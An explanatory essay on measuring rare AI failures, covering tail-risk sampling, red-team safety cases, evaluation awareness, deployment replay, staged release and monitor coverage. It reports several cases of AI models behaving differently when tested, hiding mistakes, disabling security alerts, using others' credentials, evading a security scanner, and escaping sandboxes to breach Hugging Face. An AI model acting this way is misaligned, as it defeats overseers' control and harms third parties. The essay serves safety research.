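Forecasts need good estimates of p, but to see a one-in-10,000 behaviour even a few times by repeated sampling, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can give a safe answer to a request once and still give harmful answers to it in other samples. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreak attempts, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

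Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more probable under the unsafe version therefore gets a weight of 1/1,000. The average weight over all the sampled answers, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates p for the real model. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

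The estimates also show that p for one wording of a request is a poor guide to p for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, p rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test set with only one wording of each request could therefore badly understate the risk.

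They then used the estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the remaining 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than it sounds, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and, since the split was random, most of the "unseen" requests were probably rewordings of ones the researchers had already measured. The method also requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

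Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate the share of inputs that lead a model to a particular output when it always chooses its most probable one. They used three tiny language models and chose single tokens that the models produced for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates by running each model on more than four billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

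Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Here, it meant searching for inputs that produced the token and then correcting for how unusual those inputs were. But that search is a form of red-teaming. If it finds no input that triggers the failure, the estimate is zero, and the tester has learnt no more than from a test that found no failures.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't need an example of the failure. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 records this yields over four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

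They remain interested in such methods because estimating how often a model fails can be easy even when finding a failure is not. Suppose a model computed a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output to its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output would be hopeless, but anyone could calculate how often that output should occur by treating the outputs as random.

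Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that recombining the parts tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, because parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. They propose instead that the tester work in stages, keeping the cases closest to failure, generating new cases near them, and repeating the process. If each stage keeps a tenth of the cases, five stages reach events with a probability of one in 100,000.

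On tiny models like Wu and Hilton's, the staged method often gave the best estimates when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimates could score best. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that method. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted their raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice wouldn't know.

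Researchers have begun to apply staged estimation to commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives an excessively long response, using only the text of its answers and as few as 200 queries. They tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a mathematical procedure generated their prompts, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds tools for studying what rare outputs look like as well as how often they occur. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured readability in a model trained on very short stories.

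The behaviours in these studies are simpler than the ones that worry developers most. A filter could block a single bad token, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge, and an overlong answer mainly wastes money. Serious harm is more likely to involve long passages of text or a series of actions. In those cases, the tester must also trust the person or system that judges the result.

### How much effort a safeguard withstands

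Forecasts based on a fixed source of queries don't cover attackers who adapt. For these attackers, the more useful measure is how many hours a skilled person needs to get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards.

The total number of red-team hours alone is weak evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak. Suppose ten experts each spend 100 hours trying to jailbreak a model, and all of them fail. If successes came at a constant rate, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about one success per 330 hours. Ten thousand equally skilled attackers who each tried for an hour could still succeed about 30 times. Even one success may be enough to let many others jailbreak the model if the finder publishes the method.

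In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could use red-team effort to estimate expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They note that companies had already run large red-teaming exercises, but that the results were hard to connect to real decisions. Their developer is hypothetical, and their attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

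The developer asks experts to write a set of requests that represent the help such an attacker would need. Paid red-teamers then try to get useful answers to these requests. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting around the safeguards.

Account bans would interrupt red-teaming, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded total. It decides how much to add by measuring, in a separate test, how long it takes to evade the identity checks and open a new account.

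### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer then estimates the expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the average damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Experts estimate this chance for someone with no AI assistant and for someone with an assistant that has no safeguards.

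The red team's results provide the third estimate, for an assistant with safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker makes the same requests in the same order as he would without safeguards, but loses time on each one. Let Q be the number of requests he would make per week without safeguards and E(r) the time he needs to get r requests past them. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

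where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. If an attacker needs four extra weeks to get through two weeks' worth of requests, his chance after six weeks with the guarded assistant is the same as after two weeks with the unguarded one. The risk that the guarded assistant adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the harm with no assistant uses the curve for the unguarded one, which seems to be another slip.)

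As an invented example, suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, and nine of them give up after four weeks while one continues for 20. With an unguarded assistant, the chance of success is zero for the first two weeks and then rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, reaching 0.4 per cent at four weeks and 3.6 per cent at 20. With no assistant, the persistent attacker has a 0.2 per cent chance and the others have none. The expected damage is $2 million a year with no assistant and $72 million with the unguarded one.

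Now suppose safeguards triple the time that everything takes. The persistent attacker achieves in 20 weeks what would have taken him less than seven without them, and the other nine attackers fail. The expected damage falls to about $9 million a year, of which the assistant adds about $7 million, compared with $70 million without safeguards.

More than half of that reduction comes from the nine people who give up early. If they were willing to persist for 12 weeks, the expected damage with the guarded assistant would be about $45 million a year instead of $9 million. But the red team measured only the tripling. The number of attackers, their patience, their chances of success and the damage came from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose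 cautious values.

The argument also depends on the red-teamers being at least as capable as the attackers, the requests representing what attackers want, and the model behaving in the test as it does in use. The assumption that attempts are independent is especially fragile. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak (a simple procedure that works on almost any request), E(r) drops to nearly zero for everybody at once. In the invented example, the added risk would then rise back towards $70 million a year.

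Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team continue after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks, and by committing the developer to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. When they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. This result depends on the example's settings. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes days or needs only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases for future work.

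### A common scale for jailbreaks

Developers who want to compare red-team findings need to describe them in the same way. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four points:

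- how much the attacker gains over tools that are already available
- how many unrelated kinds of attack the jailbreak works for
- how little skill it takes to use
- how easy it is to find

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The attacker's gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating up or down.

The last two scores are rough measures of effort. On ease of discovery, for example, zero means finding the jailbreak takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and three means anyone can look it up. These scores could help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but they are too coarse for Clymer and colleagues' calculation, which requires an estimate of effort in hours.

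They also can't show a trend in safety over several years, because the scale measures the attacker's gain relative to the tools available at the time. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak could drop from three to zero even if the developer never fixed it. The scale also applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has found, so a short list of severe ones could mean either strong safeguards or a weak search. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime.

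## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use

The bounds and forecasts described so far assume that test queries resemble the queries a deployed model will receive, and that the model behaves the same way on both. If either assumption is false, even a very large test with no failures can be misleading about how the model will behave in real use.

Suppose a developer sends a model 30,000 independent requests in English and gets no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate for such requests is one in 10,000. After release, 5 per cent of requests are in Swahili, which the test didn't include. If the model gave a harmful answer to every Swahili request, one answer in 20 would be harmful in real use, and the test would still have found no harmful answers.

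To apply the bound to real use, the developer needs a linking assumption, a claim about how the test relates to deployment that rests on something other than the test result. One possibility is that no type of request is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test. Let t(x) and d(x) be the shares of request x in the test and in deployment, and p(x) the probability that it produces harm. Then

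harm rate in deployment = Σ d(x)p(x) = Σ t(x) × [d(x)/t(x)] × p(x) ≤ k × harm rate in the test

If 0.5 per cent of the test requests had been in Swahili, and the requests within each language were otherwise alike, k would be 10 and the bound would rise to one in 1,000. If the test had included no Swahili, k would be infinite and there would be no bound.

A model that can recognise tests by some cue creates the same problem, and more tests with that cue can't fix it. Suppose half of the unsafe models a developer might have built would spot the tests and behave well throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 50 per cent chance of passing every test, so clean results can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur points out more generally that if a model follows one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that policy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

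### Measuring evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it identifies an interaction as a test, whether or not it is one. Researchers can check for this by asking the model whether it is being tested, reading its reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that used direct questions. Researchers from MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, showed nine models 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models labelled too many transcripts as tests, and sometimes the question itself hinted at the answer. Direct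 questions therefore measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would suspect one unprompted.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave each GPT-5.2 transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the transcript was a test. They compared the answers with what GPT-5.2 had written in its original chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Other monitors searched that text for remarks about being tested and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

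| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model could identify nearly every scheming test, but mentioned being tested in only about a quarter of them. The absence of such a mention in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test. The detector relied mostly on obvious features of the tests' format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, so some cues may be easy to remove.

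Internal signals might show when a model recognises that it is being tested without saying so. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which inhibiting one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour, which suggests that recognising the test had improved the model's results.

Evaluation awareness can increase even when nobody trains for it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post also published by OpenAI, examines reasoning of this kind that became more common during capabilities training. Among released models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card, which thezvi quotes. Anthropic's 2026 Risk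 Report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, warns that imperfect measurements may lead researchers to underestimate how consistently models recognise tests.

### Tests don't always flatter

A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested, and a small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

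Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks its researchers could find, many of which encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but could be induced to help when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A test with a visible grader would have made the model look more dangerous than it was in ordinary conversation.

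OpenAI found that a test made models that had not been deliberately corrupted look worse than they were in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real situations, taken from de-identified logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

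The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. Their success depended heavily on which behaviour they identified as being tested. When they correctly identified it as respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they misidentified it as resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads), they succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. This makes sense because a warning in a file can look like a planted instruction, and a model that treats it as one would ignore it.

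Those two percentages don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. The models may have guessed correctly in the cases where the warning was clearest, and would have respected it anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Saying that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it substantially. This is evidence that the guess affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that wrong guesses account for the whole gap. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so they may also have been harder.

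The percentages for real use also need careful interpretation. Hsu and Arnesen found remarks about being tested in at least 4.6 per cent of real cases, more than 250 times the rate Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT conversations. The studies used different models, and coding sessions that contain a warning are an unusual sample. These figures illustrate why a claim about evaluation awareness needs to state its conditions, its denominator and how the researchers scored it, as *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) argues in a survey of 373 studies.

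Even with the gap, the test was useful for comparing models. In its December post on measuring alignment, OpenAI reported that models which scored better in the test also tended to do better in production. The evidence is limited because it covers only six models, but it suggests that a developer could use the scores to notice when a new version is worse than the last.

The developer can't use the scores to estimate how often a model will respect warnings in deployment. If a new model scored 46 per cent and its gap fell within the range of the other six, its success rate in real use could be from about 56 to 83 per cent. The developer also shouldn't treat the gap as a safety margin, because it might reverse in a model that correctly guessed the purpose of the test. Fable 5.2's response to one added line shows how quickly that could happen.

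### Replaying real conversations

More realistic tests can address both the unrepresentative inputs and the cues that give tests away. Anthropic has started to build some of its test scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, go further with deployment simulation, in which a new model answers requests that real users sent to its predecessor. The procedure has five steps:

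1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Remove identifying information and everything after each sampled message, but keep the earlier conversation.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had recorded before.
4. Fix a method of grading each known kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
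5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The assumption linking tests to real use is now that the next few months of use will resemble the last few. This is much easier to defend than a claim that real users' prompts resemble a list of invented ones. The fifth step also makes it possible to check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

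Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The researchers compared simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which were built from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the real rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing tests did so in 7.

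A forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was harder for simulation to beat. Simulation was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the data didn't support the researchers' prediction that it would be more accurate. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be. Still, a forecast of no change gives a developer no warning when a new model is worse, and getting that warning is the main reason to run a simulation.

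The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. At a billion replies a day, the forecast would mean 17,000 cases a day, and the actual rate would mean 352,000.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the requests and the model were the same as in real use, any difference had to come from the simulated environment. This difference was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they say they have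 since fixed.

Simulation might also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This was only one successful test, on a known and fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more, and their search of real conversations found none. But at a billion answers a day, a fault just below that threshold would occur nearly 30,000 times daily.

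Replayed conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests than ordinary tests were. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Metagaming occurred in 0.076 per cent of replayed conversations and 0.12 per cent of real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this comparison, whereas a new model would be continuing its predecessor's and might notice that the earlier replies weren't in its own style.

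### What replay leaves out

Privacy limits which conversations a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves at a company that uses it to process confidential documents. Outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

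Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. If the new model runs a different command from the old one, the record contains no response to it. Letting an unreleased model run the command on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model supply the response. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

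They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. Without any of these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but the test covered only sessions for which OpenAI had saved the full state of the code, and a stronger model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI warned in December that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that an environment is artificial.

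Old conversations also can't show how people will respond to a new model, because the method replaces only one reply and misses what the user would have said next. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, and one turn may be enough for ordinary users. The limitation is more serious for misuse, because an attacker whose recorded prompts targeted the old model's weaknesses would look for different ones in the new model.

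Ordinary use changes too. In the GPT-5 series, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which would help with gradual changes in use but not with a new product. For example, conversations recorded before OpenAI introduced its dots can't show what a model will do when it can sign in to a user's accounts.

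Detecting very rare failures takes more conversations than anyone is likely to replay. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, much like importance sampling. But this method cannot detect a failure that none of the old conversations would trigger.

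OpenAI looks for those failures by giving auditor agents large amounts of computing power and letting them alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. These findings prove that the models are capable of such behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will happen in real use, because the agents deliberately search for situations that produce it.

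## Evidence from live deployment

A developer has to let someone use the model to learn what replayed conversations leave out. In a staged release, the developer gives it to a small group, watches for faults and fixes them, then widens access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages for the company's models. Researchers first keep a model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. Employees then use it under close monitoring before customers get access.

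### What each stage can show

The rule of three applies to live use as well as tests, and live use provides far more interactions. Suppose a developer spends 30 days on each of four stages and sees no harmful interactions.

| Who has access | Interactions a day | Clean interactions in 30 days | 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate | Failures a day this allows at the start of the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
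| 1,000 employees | 20,000 | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 2 |
| Invited customers | 400,000 | 12 million | 1 in 4 million | 10 |
| 1 per cent of users | 40 million | 1.2 billion | 1 in 400 million | 10 |
| Everyone | 4 billion | 120 billion | 1 in 40 billion | – |

The last column shows why it makes sense to widen access gradually. If the developer had gone straight from employees to everyone, the bound would have allowed up to 20,000 failures on the first day instead of two.

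If the true harm rate is one in ten million, the employees will probably see no failures. The invited customers have about a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one during their month, and the 1 per cent group will see about four a day. A developer who notices the first failure and withdraws the model at once will have found the fault after only a few failures, whereas a full release would have produced 400 on its first day.

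A developer who widens access this quickly should expect to find a failure. Littlewood and Strigini give an observer with no useful prior knowledge even odds of seeing a clean run double in length. More generally, after n clean interactions, the chance that the next m are also clean is about n/(n + m). The second stage in the table is 20 times as large as the first, so after a clean first stage this observer would give the second less than a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure.

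The bounds also assume that each group uses the model in much the same way as the next group will. OpenAI notes that internal use reflects its researchers' workflows and may not generalise to other settings. The assumption is even weaker for misuse, because a developer won't knowingly invite the people most likely to attack the model.

### Harms that show up too late

Staged release reveals failures by letting them happen, so it is the wrong way to test for irreversible harms. The table's third stage could support a claim that the model provides fewer than one nerve-agent recipe per 400 million interactions, but if the claim were false, the developer might find out when someone is poisoned. OpenAI accepts that some failures are too serious to risk in deployment.

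Other harms take time to appear. Someone who gets instructions for a poison in the first week may not use them for a year. If a harm takes 90 days to appear, a 30-day stage will end before anyone sees it, however often the model has caused it.

Developers can take weeks to find evidence that is already in their records. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its own working notes on 18 July 2026. The company discovered this on 9 August, 22 days later. At a harm rate of one in ten million, a 22-day delay would allow 88 failures if 1 per cent of users had the model and 8,800 if everyone did.

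A failure can also disable the monitoring that would detect it. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had turned off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications.

### Correcting for missed incidents

"No incidents observed" means that no monitor or person noticed one. If a monitor catches a share s of all incidents, and investigators weed out its false alarms, then

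true incident rate = confirmed incident rate / s

If a monitor catches a fraction s of incidents and finds none in n interactions, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/(ns) instead of 3/n. A monitor that catches one incident in ten would weaken the third-stage bound in the table from one in 400 million to one in 40 million.

The correction matters most when a developer compares models. Long-running agents write summaries of their work so that they can continue after their memory fills up. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring found agents telling themselves to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The true rate also fell eightfold only if the monitoring caught the same share of cases in both models. If, to use invented figures, it caught 80 per cent of Sol's cases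 and 10 per cent of Astra's, the true rate would be about 2.7 per cent for both. A developer can't assume that s, the share caught, stays constant, because OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

One way to estimate s is to check a random sample of what the monitor let through. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, do the first screening, and an AI reviewer examines what they flag. The reviewer also receives a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes passed, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. (Traffic from the company's most advanced training runs and from its employees' use of Codex skips the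 probes and goes straight to the reviewer.)

As an invented example, say the probes lead to 40 confirmed incidents and the reviewer finds two more in the random sample, which covers a twentieth of the unflagged traffic. This suggests that the probes missed about 40 incidents and caught about half of the total. But an estimate based on two incidents is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for missed incidents runs from about 5 to 144, which puts s between 22 and 89 per cent. If the reviewer had found none, the probes could still plausibly have missed 60.

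The sample can't reveal incidents that the reviewer fails to recognise. To find those, the developer needs a detector that works differently, such as one OpenAI has described that looks for signs in users' reactions that a model has let them down, even when they haven't realised it. If the monitor finds 40 incidents, the reaction-based detector finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then the monitor caught two-thirds of the incidents that the other detector found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 40 would imply a total of about 60. This estimate works only if the two detectors miss incidents independently. A lie that fools both the reviewer and the user would be on neither list, and the estimated total would be too low.

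Training can also change s. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct, which lowers the recorded rate but not the true rate. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company therefore keeps the sample in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Its October post doesn't give the detection rates, according to Diario TI, so outsiders can't adjust the company's incident counts for those the monitors missed.

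### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the fullest public account of a staged release that went wrong and recovered. It describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. A limited number of employees were using the model under monitoring when it began to do things that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured.

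In one case the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, but after an hour of trying, the model found a weakness and submitted the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Tests written for models that give up quickly would have been unlikely to reveal this behaviour.

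OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Publishing a faster way to train a small model did no obvious damage, but OpenAI couldn't have taken back the method even if it had been more dangerous.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem and tried to get them, although they were private. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting round the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to judge the whole sequence of steps, because each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the combined result.

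The company paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new adversarial tests, and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in production.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, since forgetting them had contributed to the problem.
- It built a monitor that reads the entire session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

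OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks without serious circumvention.

This evidence is encouraging but has obvious weaknesses. OpenAI didn't report how many actions were caught and missed. The environments came from the same failures that had inspired the safeguards, so good results don't show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing again, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect. The "low severity" of the misses sometimes depended on luck. One missed command would have shut down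 every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the company for the pause and the candour but doubts that monitoring will be enough as models get better at evading it. On this view, learning from deployment can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying cause. If they only patch each failure as it appears, the cause remains and may show itself later in a more capable model. OpenAI's memory training did address a cause. The new monitor addresses the consequences, and a quiet few weeks afterwards can't show whether the model has stopped wanting to get round restrictions or has merely met fewer occasions to try.

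### The Hugging Face incident

Also in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, OpenAI had asked the models to carry out advanced cyberattacks in an internal evaluation, with the filters that normally prevent such activity switched off. The models escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they got access to test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it before OpenAI's role became public.

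According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in the evaluations where the incident began. The monitors had no chance of detecting misbehaviour there, so any number of days without an alert would have been no evidence that the model was behaving safely.

OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company believes this would have given its staff time to step in before the models reached any external service.

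An alert would have helped in the Hugging Face incident only if someone had read it in time. According to Diario TI, OpenAI lets alerts wake staff at any hour only for its most advanced training runs. Alerts from other traffic reach responders during working hours, and the company has turned off alerts for employees' use of Codex because there are too many false alarms. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation, not a training run. If the same rules applied and the alert came on a Friday evening, 30 hours might pass before anyone saw it. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

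In September, during a training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, Business Today reports. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune.

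### Why a live catch counts for more than a replay

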